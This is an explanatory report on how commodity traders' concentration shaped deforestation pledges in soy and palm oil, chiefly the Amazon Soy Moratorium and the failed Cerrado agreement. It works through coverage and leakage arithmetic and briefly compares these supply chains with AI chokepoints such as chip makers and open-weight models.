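# Trader concentration and deforestation pledges in soy and palm oil, and whether AI has comparable chokepoints

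## How a supply chain narrows, and what a refusal at the narrow point does

The spread of soy and palm oil farming has destroyed a great deal of tropical forest. Soy goes mainly into animal feed and cooking oil, and palm oil into packaged food, soap and fuel. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* (zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues, 2022) lists soy, palm oil, cattle and cocoa as the four leading drivers of commodity deforestation between 2001 and 2015. Many farms and plantations grow soy and palm oil, but a few traders handle most exports. A trader here means a company that buys a crop from growers or middlemen, stores or processes it, and exports it.

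Since the mid-2000s, campaigners have pressed traders for zero-deforestation commitments, promises not to buy crops grown on land cleared after a stated cut-off date. In the best-known case, the Amazon Soy Moratorium of 2006, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy or finance soy from recently cleared Amazon land. The agreement collapsed in 2026. Artificial intelligence also has narrow points, including the makers of advanced chips and the companies that rent out computing power, so the record of soy and palm oil bears on whether a few companies could bind the AI sector too.

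### The hourglass

A diagram in the conservation organisation WWF's 2012 brochure *Better Production for a Living Planet* shows 300 to 500 companies between 1.5 billion producers and seven billion consumers, controlling about 70 percent of the choice. The figures cover fifteen commodities, from timber and soy to farmed shrimp. People in the field call this shape an hourglass.

The supply chain narrows at the traders mostly because moving a cheap, bulky good a long way is expensive. A trader needs silos near the farms, space at a river or sea terminal, and often a crushing plant or refinery, and it has to pay for most of this before the first tonne arrives. A hypothetical terminal that costs $20 million a year to own, whether or not it is used, adds $20 to the cost of each tonne if it handles one million tonnes a year, but $4 if it handles five million. Where margins are thin, the owner of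 the emptier terminal sells the business or goes bankrupt.

Shipping also gives large traders an advantage. A bulk carrier in the grain trade commonly holds 60,000 tonnes or more. At a yield of about three tonnes per hectare, 60,000 tonnes is the harvest of 20,000 hectares. Even a Brazilian farm of 1,000 hectares would fill only a twentieth of the hold. The rest has to be gathered from other farms, and a company with silos across a whole state can do that more cheaply than a newcomer.

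Traders also finance part of the soy crop, because farmers need seed and fertiliser months before they have anything to sell. Lending on that scale takes cheap capital and enough borrowers in enough places for the lender to survive a local drought. A trader that refuses to buy from a farm can also refuse to lend to it, so the farm can lose next year's fertiliser as well as this year's sale.

All this is possible because one tonne of a commodity can replace another. A soybean contract sets limits on moisture, oil content, foreign matter and damaged beans. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues point out that the grades don't cover where or how a farmer grew the beans, so a trader can fill an order from whichever region is cheapest that week. Because the beans are interchangeable, it is also hard to tell refused soy from other soy later.

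The hourglass simplifies the chain, which often has another layer of middlemen near the farms because contracting with every grower would cost a trader more than contracting with a cooperative or local dealer. Oil palm fruit spoils unless a mill processes it within 48 hours, so hundreds of local mills operate between the plantations and the refineries. In Côte d'Ivoire, eight companies handled about 61 percent of cocoa exports in 2019, but none of them bought directly from small farmers. The median cooperative supplying one of the eight, Barry Callebaut, had 504 member farms.

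### Terms

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain where a few companies handle most of the supply, so a refusal by them is hard to get around. Economists measure how much the largest few companies handle with the concentration ratio, which is their combined market share. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues report that four companies handled 64 percent of Indonesia's palm oil exports in 2018, and seven handled 62.5 percent of soy exports from Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay.

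Coverage is the share of a market's purchases or sales made by companies bound by a pledge. It can be zero in a market with three buyers if none of them signs, and 90 percent in a market with fifty if enough of them do. An outside route is any buyer or supplier not bound by the pledge that can still take the refused goods or serve the refused customers. Leakage is the part of the pledge's effect lost when the activity moves to an outside route or another region.

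Traders source indirectly when they buy through a middleman instead of from the grower. Among traders for which zu Ermgassen and colleagues could classify more than half of the supply, indirect purchases made up 12 to 42 percent for soy and 15 to 90 percent for palm oil. Middlemen matter because most companies began by checking only the farms they bought from directly. Brazil's big meat-packers promised in 2009 to keep deforestation out of their Amazon supply chains and built systems to monitor their direct suppliers. Several of them announced only in 2020 that they would also monitor the ranches further back, where the calves come from. In one study that zu Ermgassen and colleagues cite, 12 percent of beef exports from two Brazilian states had a link to potentially illegal deforestation through direct suppliers, and 48 percent did when indirect suppliers were included.

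A company can stop buying from suppliers who clear forest while the forest keeps shrinking at the same rate. For this reason, Garrett, Levy and colleagues (2019) distinguish three kinds of success in *Criteria for effective zero-deforestation commitments*. A pledge can end deforestation among one company's suppliers, among all producers of the crop in a region, or in that region without any increase elsewhere. Companies control the first outcome, but campaigners mostly want the third.

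### Why campaigners went to the middle

Jason Clay, a senior vice president at WWF in the United States, presented the campaign theory to a general audience in 2010. He had tried a different method in the late 1980s, when he helped launch a rainforest ice cream made with Brazil nuts in the hope that income from the nuts would make the forest worth more standing. The venture came to handle about 15 to 22 percent of the world's Brazil-nut trade, at two to three times the usual price. By his own account it failed despite that share, because the people who gathered nuts were not the people who cut the trees. He concluded that he should have been working on beef, lumber and soy.

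In *How big brands can help save biodiversity* (2010), Clay argues that the world's 6.9 billion consumers, who speak 350 major languages, and 1.5 billion producers are too numerous to reach. But 300 to 500 companies control 70 percent or more of the trade in each of fifteen commodities, and the hundred largest are involved in about a quarter of the trade in all fifteen. He estimates that if those hundred demanded sustainable goods, 40 to 50 percent of production would follow. WWF's brochure gives a higher ratio, with a 20 percent shift in demand moving up to 50 percent of production.

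Neither source shows how it derives the multiplier, though much depends on it. One plausible mechanism is that a farmer who sells to several buyers may find it simpler to meet the strictest buyer's standard on the whole farm than to run two systems. This requires that the buyer's business be worth the effort and that the standard be cheap to meet, which it may not be if the farmer has to forgo expanding onto new land.

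Companies also followed through more slowly than the theory suggested. WWF-India's *How do we transform markets?* counts about three-quarters of the hundred companies as having taken first steps, such as joining an industry roundtable, which commits a company to little. *Leading consumer goods companies slow to deliver on sustainable sourcing* (2016) summarises a WWF review from the same year, which found that only 22 large consumer goods companies, 9 percent of those analysed, had made quantified, dated commitments to buy all or most of their commodities certified to credible standards.

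Marine scientists drew a similar idea from ecology, where a keystone species has far more influence on its surroundings than its numbers would suggest. In *Transnational Corporations as ‘Keystone Actors’ in Marine Ecosystems*, Österblom, Jouffray and colleagues (2015) identified thirteen seafood companies, about half a percent of those registered worldwide, that handled 11 to 16 percent of the global marine catch. They define a "keystone actor" as a company that dominates revenue and volume in its sector, controls important segments of production, connects ecosystems through its subsidiaries, and influences how governments manage the resource. They hoped that leadership by such companies would spread through the industry. *Keystone actors do not act alone*, a later article on the clothing industry, cautions that companies deal with one another in ways that organisms in an ecosystem do not.

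Several of the scientists then tried the method. *Scientific mobilization of keystone actors for biosphere stewardship* (Österblom, Folke and colleagues, 2022) describes how ten of the largest seafood companies, with about 10 percent of the world's catch, formed a joint body called SeaBOS. The account is friendly, since its authors helped to run the process, but it records the difficulties. Competition lawyers sat in on meetings, and the members set dated goals on illegal fishing and forced labour but failed to reach joint climate goals. The method can therefore get rival chief executives to meet and agree on something, but it is still a hypothesis that the rest of the industry will follow.

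The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group is more likely to act together than a large one. When everyone in a group gets a benefit whether or not they paid for it, each member does best if the others pay. In a small group, though, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a monitoring system costs $10 million and prevents $100 million in reputational losses to the soy trade, with the benefit divided by market share. A trader with 15 percent of the market gains $15 million and would buy the system alone. A farmer with a hundredth of one percent gains $10,000 and waits for others to act. Members of a small group also notice at once when one of them cheats.

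Those same features help a small group fix prices, which is why competition authorities watch for them. Clay told his audience that "we need collusion", and named Cargill and Bunge, two of the largest grain traders, as companies that should work together. He meant cooperation on standards, but a competition authority may be unable or unwilling to distinguish that from price fixing.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence" that global networks of finance, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it to watch what passes through or to shut others out. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service that banks use for international payments. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under European Union rules and American pressure, and its owners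 had little say. If companies can close a chokepoint voluntarily, a government can also order them to close it or keep it open.

### The arithmetic of a refusal

Coverage can be high and still change nothing. Let *s* be coverage, and let *q* be the share of the crop grown on newly cleared land. Assume for the moment that outside buyers purchase a fixed amount and do not care where their soy comes from. They take a share 1 − *s* of the crop, so they can absorb all of the refused soy as long as *q* is no larger than that. Some of it goes unsold only when

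*q* > 1 − *s*,

and the unsold share of the crop is then *q* − (1 − *s*).

Take an invented crop of 1,000 tonnes, of which 100 come from newly cleared land, so that *q* is 10 percent.

| Coverage | Outside buyers' total purchases | Cleared-land soy they buy | Cleared-land soy left unsold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 400 tonnes | 100 tonnes | none |
| 90 percent | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes | none |
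| 95 percent | 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes |

When the signatories buy 60 percent of all soy, their refusal only changes who buys the soy from newly cleared land. If every company had been buying that soy in proportion to its size, the signatories held 60 of the 100 tonnes. They swap those 60 tonnes with the outside buyers for the same amount of clean soy. Each signatory can then truthfully report that it buys no soy from new clearings, and the farmers who cleared land have lost nothing. At 90 percent, the outside buyers need just enough soy to take all 100 tonnes. At 95 percent, half of the cleared-land soy has no buyer.

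In this example, refusal has no effect until the companies refusing handle more than 90 percent of the trade. Clay's hundred companies handle a quarter, so their refusal could not strand any of the crop unless more than three-quarters of it came from new clearings. Otherwise, they could have an effect only through the pull of their demand or by example.

When signatories buy through unchecked middlemen, the pledge covers less of the market even if no one leaves it. If signatories make 95 percent of purchases but buy a fifth of their soy through dealers without checking its origin, they are refusing on only 76 percent of the market. The outside route grows from 50 tonnes to 240, and all 100 tonnes find a buyer again, so a count of signatures overstates the refusal. Mueller, Vasconcelos and Thomson (2025), in *Leveraging supply chains for climate action*, traced 58 percent of the deforestation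 and peat emissions linked to major farm exports from Brazil, Indonesia and Côte d'Ivoire to seven traders of beef, palm oil and wood pulp. All seven had published zero-deforestation or no-conversion commitments. The emissions figures are for 2022 and average over the five years before it, so they are little guide to the latest purchases, but they show how much a published commitment can differ from an actual refusal to buy.

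A pledge's effect can grow over time, however, because the cut-off date stays fixed and every new clearing adds to the stock of refused land. Suppose soy from cleared land starts at zero and grows by two percentage points of the crop a year. A pledge with 90 percent coverage would have no effect for five years, because buyers outside it could take the other 10 percent. After that, soy from newly cleared land should level off near the amount those buyers can take. If that amount stays fixed, the pledge limits the cleared area but does not reduce it to zero.

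National figures can also mislead, because farmers sell to silos within trucking distance. Where signatories own every silo within 200 kilometres, their pledge covers 100 percent of the local market whatever the national figure, and a farmer they refuse must pay for a longer haul to reach any other buyer. Garrett and colleagues also note that a company with a small presence in many regions can easily meet its pledge by buying only from long-cleared farms, without changing what happens in any of those regions.

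### The discount, and what happens when outsiders grow

Farmers rarely let soy rot when traders refuse it. If there is more refused soy than the other buyers want, sellers undercut one another and farmers receive a lower price. The effect on the forest depends on the price a farmer expects when deciding whether to clear land.

Suppose soy sells for $400 a tonne, growing and hauling it costs $300, and clearing the land costs $40 a tonne when spread over the years of use (all figures are invented). Soy from new land then earns a profit of $60 a tonne, so clearing is unprofitable if the farmer expects a discount of more than 15 percent. It also loses money on average if the farmer expects full price but has less than an 85 percent chance of finding a buyer. In the 1,000-tonne example, the chance falls to 85 percent when coverage reaches 91.5 percent, because the outside buyers then have room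 for only 85 of the 100 tonnes.

This calculation depends heavily on whether signatories refuse only the beans from the new field or the whole farm's crop. If they refuse only the new field's beans, the farmer risks the discount on those beans alone. If they refuse the whole crop, a farmer with 900 tonnes from old fields and 100 from a new one stands to gain $6,000 from the new field but takes the discount on all 1,000 tonnes. A discount of $6 a tonne, or 1.5 percent, is then enough to cancel that gain. Under a field-by-field rule, the farmer can also grow soy on the old land, put cattle or maize on the new, and sell everything, as Garrett and colleagues describe.

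Farmers' decisions to clear land also depend on the prices they expect several years later. A farmer who thinks the pledge will collapse has an incentive to clear now and wait for that to happen. Announcing a pledge three years before it starts gives farmers an incentive to clear before then, which is why Garrett and colleagues warn against distant deadlines.

This assumes that outside buyers stay the same size, but they have good reason to grow. At 95 percent coverage, they need only grow from 50 tonnes to 100 to take all of the refused soy. If they can grow by a factor *g*, the condition becomes *q* > *g*(1 − *s*), and the discount pays for the growth. If refused soy sells at 15 percent below the market price, an outside buyer can earn up to $60 a tonne more than the ordinary margin, or up to $6 million a year on 100,000 tonnes, which might well finance a silo or a lease at a port. The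 discount that stops a farmer from clearing land therefore also rewards new buyers. For this reason, Garrett and colleagues expect the risk of leakage to rise with coverage until the commitments cover the whole market, and they describe the likely result as a "twin-track marketplace" of committed and uncommitted buyers.

The barriers that narrowed the chain also hold back newcomers. If ports, ships and credit are expensive and slow to build up, *g* stays near one for years and the refusal works, but it fails if a rival can rent a berth and borrow money for the rest. An outside buyer also needs customers who do not ask where the product came from.

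At 95 percent coverage, the signatories want 950 tonnes of clean soy, but only 900 are available. They must bid up the price, buy less, or cheat. Monitoring costs aside, a refusal in this simple model starts to have an effect at the same coverage at which the signatories start to lose trade. The higher price for clean soy also encourages farmers to plant elsewhere, ideally on old pasture but possibly in another forest.

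### Refusing to sell

The same rule applies to a refusal to supply, with outside suppliers in place of outside buyers. Let *s* now be the share of an input's sales made by suppliers bound by a pledge, and *q* the share of purchases made by the customers they refuse. If 1,000 units are sold and the signatories sell 95 percent of them, the outside suppliers have 50 units to sell. Refused customers who want 100 units can buy those 50, while the outside suppliers' former customers switch to the signatories, but they are still 50 units short. If the signatories made 90 percent of sales, the refused customers would get all 100 units.

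Resellers replace the middlemen here, and second-hand goods and old stock add to the outside supply. The growth factor *g* varies far more than it does for grain. A new factory for a product that is hard to make can take years to build, so outside suppliers stay small. But an open-weight AI model, whose parameters anybody can download, costs almost nothing to copy, so a single outside supplier can serve every refused customer even at 99 percent coverage.

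The refused share may also be much larger than in farming. Land cleared after a recent date is a small part of all farmland, but a few customers can account for much of a supplier's sales. If the refused customers make 40 percent of purchases, the refusal starts to limit what they can buy once coverage passes 60 percent. But at 95 percent coverage, the signatories give up sales equal to 35 percent of the whole market, which companies are reluctant to do.

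### Six questions for every case

1. How much of the market do the signatories cover? The useful figure is for the place where the refused party actually trades, and it should leave out purchases or sales that nobody checks.

2. What outside routes exist, and how fast can they grow? This covers rival companies, other regions, substitutes and middlemen, together with the equipment and money a newcomer would need.

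3. Can the signatories tell what to refuse? Amaggi, a Brazilian soy trader, reported that it could trace all of its direct purchases to the farm, but only 22 percent of its indirect ones. Garrett and colleagues add that a buyer needs a record of offenders it can consult at the point of sale.

4. Who can put pressure on the signatories, and with what? Of the 52 companies with zero-deforestation commitments that Garrett and colleagues assessed, 79 percent were publicly traded and 77 percent had their legal home in the United States or Europe. A family firm that sells to buyers who never ask about origin has less to fear from a campaign.

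5. What does the refusal cost the signatories? Monitoring is the smaller part. The larger part is the trade that goes to competitors, and it decides how long a company stays once the campaigners have moved on.

6. Do law and politics permit it? Competition law may forbid a joint refusal that each company could lawfully make alone. Governments can reinforce a pledge, for instance by denying credit to farmers who clear illegally, or work against it: Garrett and colleagues mention land leases that oblige the holder to clear.

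## Soy in the Amazon: how the pact came to cover about 90 percent of purchases

Trase (2018), a research partnership that works out which trader buys soy from which municipality, counted more than 1,000 companies that exported soy from Brazil between 2005 and 2016. The six largest shipped 57 percent of the country's soy exports in 2016.

| Trader | Share of Brazil's soy exports, 2016 | Silos | Crushing plants | Port terminals |
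|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunge | 16.7 percent | 140 | 8 | 6 |
| Cargill | 13.5 percent | 140 | 6 | 5 |
| ADM | 7.9 percent | 60 | 5 | 6 |
| COFCO | 7.0 percent | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Louis Dreyfus | 6.0 percent | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| Amaggi | 5.8 percent | 30 | 2 | 2 |

If these six had refused soy from new clearings on their own, other exporters would still have bought 43 percent of the soy leaving the country. By the arithmetic of the previous section, farmers would have had to grow more than 43 percent of it on newly cleared land before any went unsold. The 62.5 percent that seven traders handled across Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay is not much higher than these six traders' 57 percent. The largest traders also change over time. COFCO, China's largest food company, entered the Brazilian export market only in 2014, when it acquired two fast-growing exporters, and was the fourth largest trader a year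 later, so a pact limited to the largest traders of 2006 would have left it out.

The Amazon pact reached further because the industry adopted it through its trade associations. In July 2006, ABIOVE, the association of vegetable oil companies, and ANEC, the National Association of Grain Exporters, announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared Amazon land. Together they accounted for 90 percent of the trade in Amazon soy, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020). The pledge therefore included medium-sized traders that campaigners were unlikely to target. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) names two of them, Fiagril and Aliança, which had exported at least 2.5 million tonnes of soy since August 2015. It also saw records of Bunge buying from Fiagril, and of Cargill and COFCO buying from Aliança. A middleman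 that has signed is supposed to check the farms it buys from by the same rule as the larger trader it sells to.

More than 25 companies eventually signed. *Brazilian soy exports and deforestation* (Pereira and Bernasconi, 2025) reports that they bought 92 percent of the region's soy in 2022, the latest year in the Trase data. That figure refers to 7 million tonnes, but the Bren School, an environmental school at the University of California, Santa Barbara, puts the 2019 Amazon harvest at 17.2 million tonnes. The most likely reason for the gap is that Trase mostly tracks exports. The pact's coverage of soy that stayed in Brazil is less certain.

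### Why the traders signed

The associations acted about three months after Greenpeace published *Eating Up the Amazon* in April 2006. The report traced soy from illegally cleared farms through a Cargill terminal at Santarém, on the Amazon river, to chicken that McDonald's sold in Europe. It estimated that the American traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM provided about 60 percent of the financing for Brazilian soy and controlled almost 80 percent of the European Union's soy-crushing capacity. Their share of crushing capacity gave European food companies leverage, because almost any of them that bought soy meal or soy-fed meat depended on one of the three. The traders also could not easily replace Europe as a customer at the time, since it took half of the soy exported from Mato Grosso, the state that grew 90 percent of the Amazon's soy. McDonald's and large food retailers made demands much like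 Greenpeace's. In early July, Cargill, Bunge, ADM, Louis Dreyfus and Amaggi accepted the ban, according to a Greenpeace fact sheet, *Atempause für den brasilianischen Regenwald*.

The financing figure is less well sourced than the crushing figure. Greenpeace took the share of crushing from a 2004 study, but for the 60 percent financing figure it quoted one researcher at Brazil's National Institute of Amazon Research. In a press release that May, Greenpeace changed the claim from 60 percent of soy financing to 60 percent of soy production.

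Signing also required little sacrifice from the traders. Cargill (2006) responded to the report by pointing out that soy covered less than 0.6 percent of the Amazon biome (the natural region of the rainforest), mostly on its fringes. Greenpeace's own figure of 1.2 million hectares is about 0.3 percent of the biome and 5 percent of the land under soy in Brazil. Toby Gardner, who headed Trase at the time, told Mongabay that signing was "really no skin off the industry's nose", because the Cerrado was a better place to expand. This helps explain why the traders signed so quickly. It is a weaker explanation of why they stayed, because the Amazon harvest more than tripled between 2006 and 2019 and the signatories expanded in the region while the pact was in force.

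### The traders' hold on farmers

Before planting, traders give farmers seed, fertiliser and farm chemicals on credit, and farmers repay them in soy at harvest, which commits part of the crop to the trader in advance. Bunge supplied inputs worth nearly $1 billion to Brazilian farmers in 2004, according to *Eating Up the Amazon*. In the same year, Amaggi grew only 15 percent of its soy on its own farms and bought the rest from about 2,000 other farmers, 45 percent of whom it had financed in advance. It could afford this because it had borrowed more than $660 million since 1999, mainly from foreign and development banks. Signatories of the pact promised not to "sell, purchase and finance" soy from cleared land, so the ban covered this credit as well as sales.

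After the harvest, farmers need somewhere to dry and store their beans. Greenpeace estimated in 2006 that Cargill and Amaggi each had 13 silos in the Amazon biome, Bunge six and ADM four. All four companies also had large silos in Sorriso, Brazil's biggest soy-growing municipality, which lies partly in the rainforest. Bunge's could hold eight million bushels, or nearly 220,000 tonnes. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues note that large farms may own silos. A farmer with storage can wait for a better price but still has to get the beans to a ship.

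Cargill owns terminals at Santarém and at Porto Velho, further west. In 2005, 787,000 tonnes of soy left Santarém, with 52 percent going to the Netherlands and 31 percent to the United Kingdom. A farmer near the river who cannot sell to Cargill must find another exporter with space at a port, or pay to truck the crop to distant southern ports, where more buyers compete.

Distance therefore makes the local market far more concentrated than the national one. In about two-thirds of the municipalities that export soy, one trader handled more than half of the exports, and in about a fifth, one trader handled all of them. Trase's *Who dominates the trade in Brazilian soy?* (2017) adds that the five largest traders bought soy in 90 percent of exporting municipalities between 2010 and 2015. In 247 municipalities, no other trader bought soy for export.

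These local figures are estimates because soy cannot be physically tracked through silos. Trase infers the most likely route from customs, tax and production records, and to do this well it needs to know who owns which silos and crushing plants. For 2020 to 2022, it could not link 15 to 18 percent of the soy to any municipality. The figures also leave out Brazilian buyers who do not export, such as poultry companies that crush soy for their own feed, so a municipality with one exporter may still have another buyer.

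### One list for every trader

A working group of traders, campaign groups and government agencies ran the pact. Each year it commissioned satellite maps of soy in the Amazon and compared them with the government's deforestation maps. It checked municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy. Rausch, in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*, puts the monitored area at 98 percent of the region's soy in the 2018/19 season, excluding clearings of 25 hectares or less. Where soy stood on land cleared after the cut-off date, the group used Brazil's rural property registry and field visits to identify the farm. It then added the farm to a list that every signatory had to consult before buying.

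Suppose two traders have silos in the same town, and each keeps its own list of offending farms. The trader with the shorter list can buy from farms that its rival turns away, and it spends less on maps. A common list removes this advantage because a farm blocked by one signatory is blocked by all of them. It also saves each company from building its own tracing system. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) lists this saving among the reasons for high compliance.

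The block applied to the whole property, so a farmer could not sell beans from old fields to a signatory and those from the new field to another buyer. As the previous section showed, even a small discount can cancel the gain from clearing when it applies to the whole crop. But only soy grown on newly cleared land triggered the block, so a grower could clear forest for cattle and keep selling soy from the old fields. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant increase in clearing for other uses on soy farms in the Amazon, compared with farms in the Cerrado.

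The signatories moved the cut-off date once, from July 2006 to July 2008, to match Brazil's revised 2012 Forest Code. This change in effect forgave two years of clearing. They renewed the pact every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely. Most of them left it in early 2026.

Few farmers broke the rule, even though buyers outside the pact could take about 10 percent of the crop. Heilmayr and colleagues report that the working group had found only 64,316 hectares of soy in breach, or 1.4 percent of the soy in the biome. One plausible reason farmers complied is the whole-property rule. Another is local monopoly, because a buyer outside the pact may be hundreds of kilometres away.

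Buyers outside the pact would also eventually have been unable to absorb all the soy its members refused. The Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the pact, so about two-thirds of today's fields are new. If farmers had kept taking 30 percent of their new soy land from forest, as they did before 2006, members would now be refusing roughly a fifth of the crop, twice what outside buyers could absorb.

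The signatories did not run short of soy they could buy. Farmers and ranchers had already cleared between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of suitable land before the cut-off date, according to Rausch, Reis and colleagues, and soy spread over old pasture instead of forest. In the same paper, which WWF-Switzerland funded, the researchers compared areas under the pact with nearby areas outside it and detected no systematic difference in the average price that farmers received. They take this as evidence against the charge that traders had used the pact to fix prices. But a few blocked farms selling at a discount would hardly change the average, so the comparison reveals little about what happened to them.

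### What happened to the forest

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found that the share of new soy land in the Amazon that came directly from forest fell from nearly a third before the pact to about 1 percent by 2014. This is strong evidence that farmers stopped planting soy on fresh clearings, but weaker evidence that the pact saved forest, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the pact's effect from everything else that changed after 2006. The share would also fall if soy growers bought old pasture and the ranchers who sold it cleared forest elsewhere.

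Heilmayr and colleagues tried to isolate the pact's effect by making three comparisons at once, a method known as triple differences. They laid a grid of points two kilometres apart over the region where the rainforest meets the Cerrado, and used satellite-based maps to establish whether and when each forested point lost its trees between 2002 and 2016. They compared the years before and after the pact, and the Amazon biome with the neighbouring Cerrado, where the pact did not apply. They also compared land that suits soy with land that does not, since a ban on soy should matter little where nobody can grow it. If Δ is the change in the yearly rate of clearing after 2006, the effect of the pact is

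(Δ Amazon soy land − Δ other Amazon land) − (Δ Cerrado soy land − Δ other Cerrado land).

The yearly rate of clearing fell by 0.98 percentage points more on the Amazon's soy land than on other Amazon land. In the Cerrado, it fell by 0.42 points more on soy land than on other land. Something other than the pact must have discouraged clearing on soy land there, perhaps lower crop prices, or fines that worried large soy growers more than ranchers. It presumably had the same effect in the Amazon, and subtracting that effect leaves 0.56 points. The full model, which also accounts for differences between municipalities and for changes in each state in each year, gives 0.66 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.98.

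This is a large effect on land where clearing had fallen to 1.1 percent a year. Over the first ten years, it amounts to 35 percent less clearing on forested land suited to soy, or 1.8 million hectares, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 2.7 million. The method also assumes that clearing in the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the pact. Nobody can test this directly, but the trends were parallel before 2006.

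### Whether the state did the work

Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84 percent between 2004 and 2012, and the decline began two years before the traders signed the pact. In 2004, the federal government started a plan that created vast protected areas, reorganised the environmental police and used near-real-time satellite data to send inspectors to new clearings. A second phase in 2008 added more monitoring and enforcement tools, according to *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement* cites an estimate that clearing from 2007 to 2011 was 75 percent lower than it would have been without fines. The paper concludes that private pledges can complement state regulation but can hardly replace it.

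Heilmayr and colleagues used geography to separate the pact's effect from that of the government's plan. The plan covered the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that includes part of the Cerrado, while the pact covered only the Amazon biome. The biome's boundary cuts through states and municipalities, so farmers on both sides faced the same federal plan and often the same state and local governments, but only those on the Amazon side had to worry about the traders' list. After 2004, clearing fell by 0.46 points across the Legal Amazon, on all kinds of land. After 2006, it fell further on soy land in the Amazon biome. This further drop persisted when the researchers accounted for government monitoring, the Central Bank's limits on loans to offending farmers, and the official blacklist of municipalities with the most clearing.

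Inspectors may have concentrated on the rainforest side of the line. If so, clearing on land unsuited to soy should also have fallen faster there, but the difference was only 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from chance. If inspectors targeted soy growers specifically, and only in the rainforest, the estimate of the pact's effect would still include the effect of enforcement.

A second test makes that less likely. The researchers grouped places in Mato Grosso and Pará by whether the working group monitored them and whether the property was in the state-backed registry.

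| Situation of the forested land | Change in yearly clearing rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Registry only, pact not in operation | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Pact only, no monitoring or registry | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Pact and monitoring | −1.14 |
| Pact and registry | −1.15 |
| Pact, monitoring and registry | −1.53 |

Registration alone did not reduce clearing. Gibbs and colleagues had similarly found that nearly a quarter of Amazon deforestation in Mato Grosso in 2014, and 32 percent in Pará, took place on registered properties. The traders' threat also had no effect where no one could check on the farmer. However, farmers who sold to signatories had more reason to register, so the registered farms may have differed from the others to begin with.

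The state therefore caused much of the decline in clearing, and the pact added to it. Heilmayr and colleagues credit the pact with about a quarter of the decline on the Amazon's soy land between 2002 and 2016. Even the pact's effect depended on public satellites and a public registry, which traders in a country without them would have had to build themselves.

The amount of forest the pact saved across Brazil is less clear. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign that clearing had moved to the nearby Cerrado or to unmonitored parts of the Amazon, but their method cannot detect effects further away. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, used an economic simulation instead. They estimate that the pact prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing between 2011 and 2016, a yearly rate close to the bottom of Heilmayr's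 range, but that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil cancelled 53 percent of it, leaving a net saving of about 190,000 hectares. They attribute the high leakage to patchy local coverage, since only a tenth of Brazil's forest lay in municipalities where committed companies bought more than 75 percent of the soy.

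## Soy in the Cerrado: the same traders without a joint ban

The Cerrado is the savannah south and east of the Amazon where farmers grow most of Brazil's soy. It contains tall forest, shrubland and open grass, and agriculture has replaced almost half of it. In *Why has the Brazilian Cerrado been left behind by voluntary environmental policies?*, Brandão, Cardoso and Garrett (2025) estimate that 3.5 million hectares were cleared there for soy between 2000 and 2021, 3.2 times the figure for the Amazon.

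The large traders that signed the Amazon pact also buy soy in the Cerrado. Seven companies with about two-thirds of the Cerrado market have individually promised to keep deforestation out of their supply, but the industry never agreed to a joint ban. If concentration alone could protect a region, the Cerrado should have fared about as well as the Amazon.

### A ban in exchange for payment

In the Cerrado Manifesto of 2017, environmental groups called on companies that buy soy and beef to help end clearing in the region. Food companies, retailers and financial institutions backed them in a statement called SOS Cerrado. That year, traders, environmental groups and government officials formed the Cerrado Working Group to negotiate an agreement.

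The environmental groups wanted a cut-off date of 2020, on the model of the Amazon pact. The traders opposed extending that pact, and the two sides settled on a plan that combined a ban with compensation. A farmer with a permit to clear land could accept payment to leave it uncleared. If the farmer cleared it after the cut-off date, the traders would refuse soy grown there, even though the clearing was legal.

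In *Using supply chain data to monitor zero deforestation commitments*, zu Ermgassen, Ayre and colleagues (2020) named the supermarket chain Tesco, the feed company Nutreco and the salmon farmer Grieg Seafood as the first participants in the compensation scheme, and hoped that other backers of the manifesto would join. Neither the scheme nor the ban took effect. Traders told Brandão and colleagues that the fund was smaller than they had expected, but environmental groups said that nobody had set a minimum.

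Who took part in the negotiations also mattered. The parties to the Amazon pact had not asked farmers to join, but in the Cerrado the traders would negotiate only if farmers took part. The farmers' associations opposed any limit on soy expansion, even one milder than the Amazon ban, and left the talks after Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in 2018. Greenpeace, which had led the Amazon campaign, also stepped back, leaving WWF to lead the environmental side.

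### The traders' reasons

The farmers' strongest argument against a moratorium in the Cerrado was their legal right to clear land. With some exceptions, a landowner in the Amazon rainforest must keep native vegetation on 80 percent of the property, compared with 20 to 35 percent in the Cerrado. On 1,000 hectares of untouched land, a farmer could therefore clear 200 hectares in the Amazon and 650 to 800 in the Cerrado, so a moratorium in the Cerrado would have taken away a much larger legal right. For *Can companies end deforestation?*, Levy (2022) interviewed people in the soy trade in Matopiba, the newest soy frontier in the north-east of the Cerrado, and found that producers felt entitled to clear land.

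A ban would also have cost the traders more in the Cerrado than in the Amazon. When they signed the Amazon pact, soy covered 11.7 million hectares of the Cerrado and 1.4 million of the Amazon. They had built silos and crushing plants in the Cerrado and needed future harvests to recover what they had spent.

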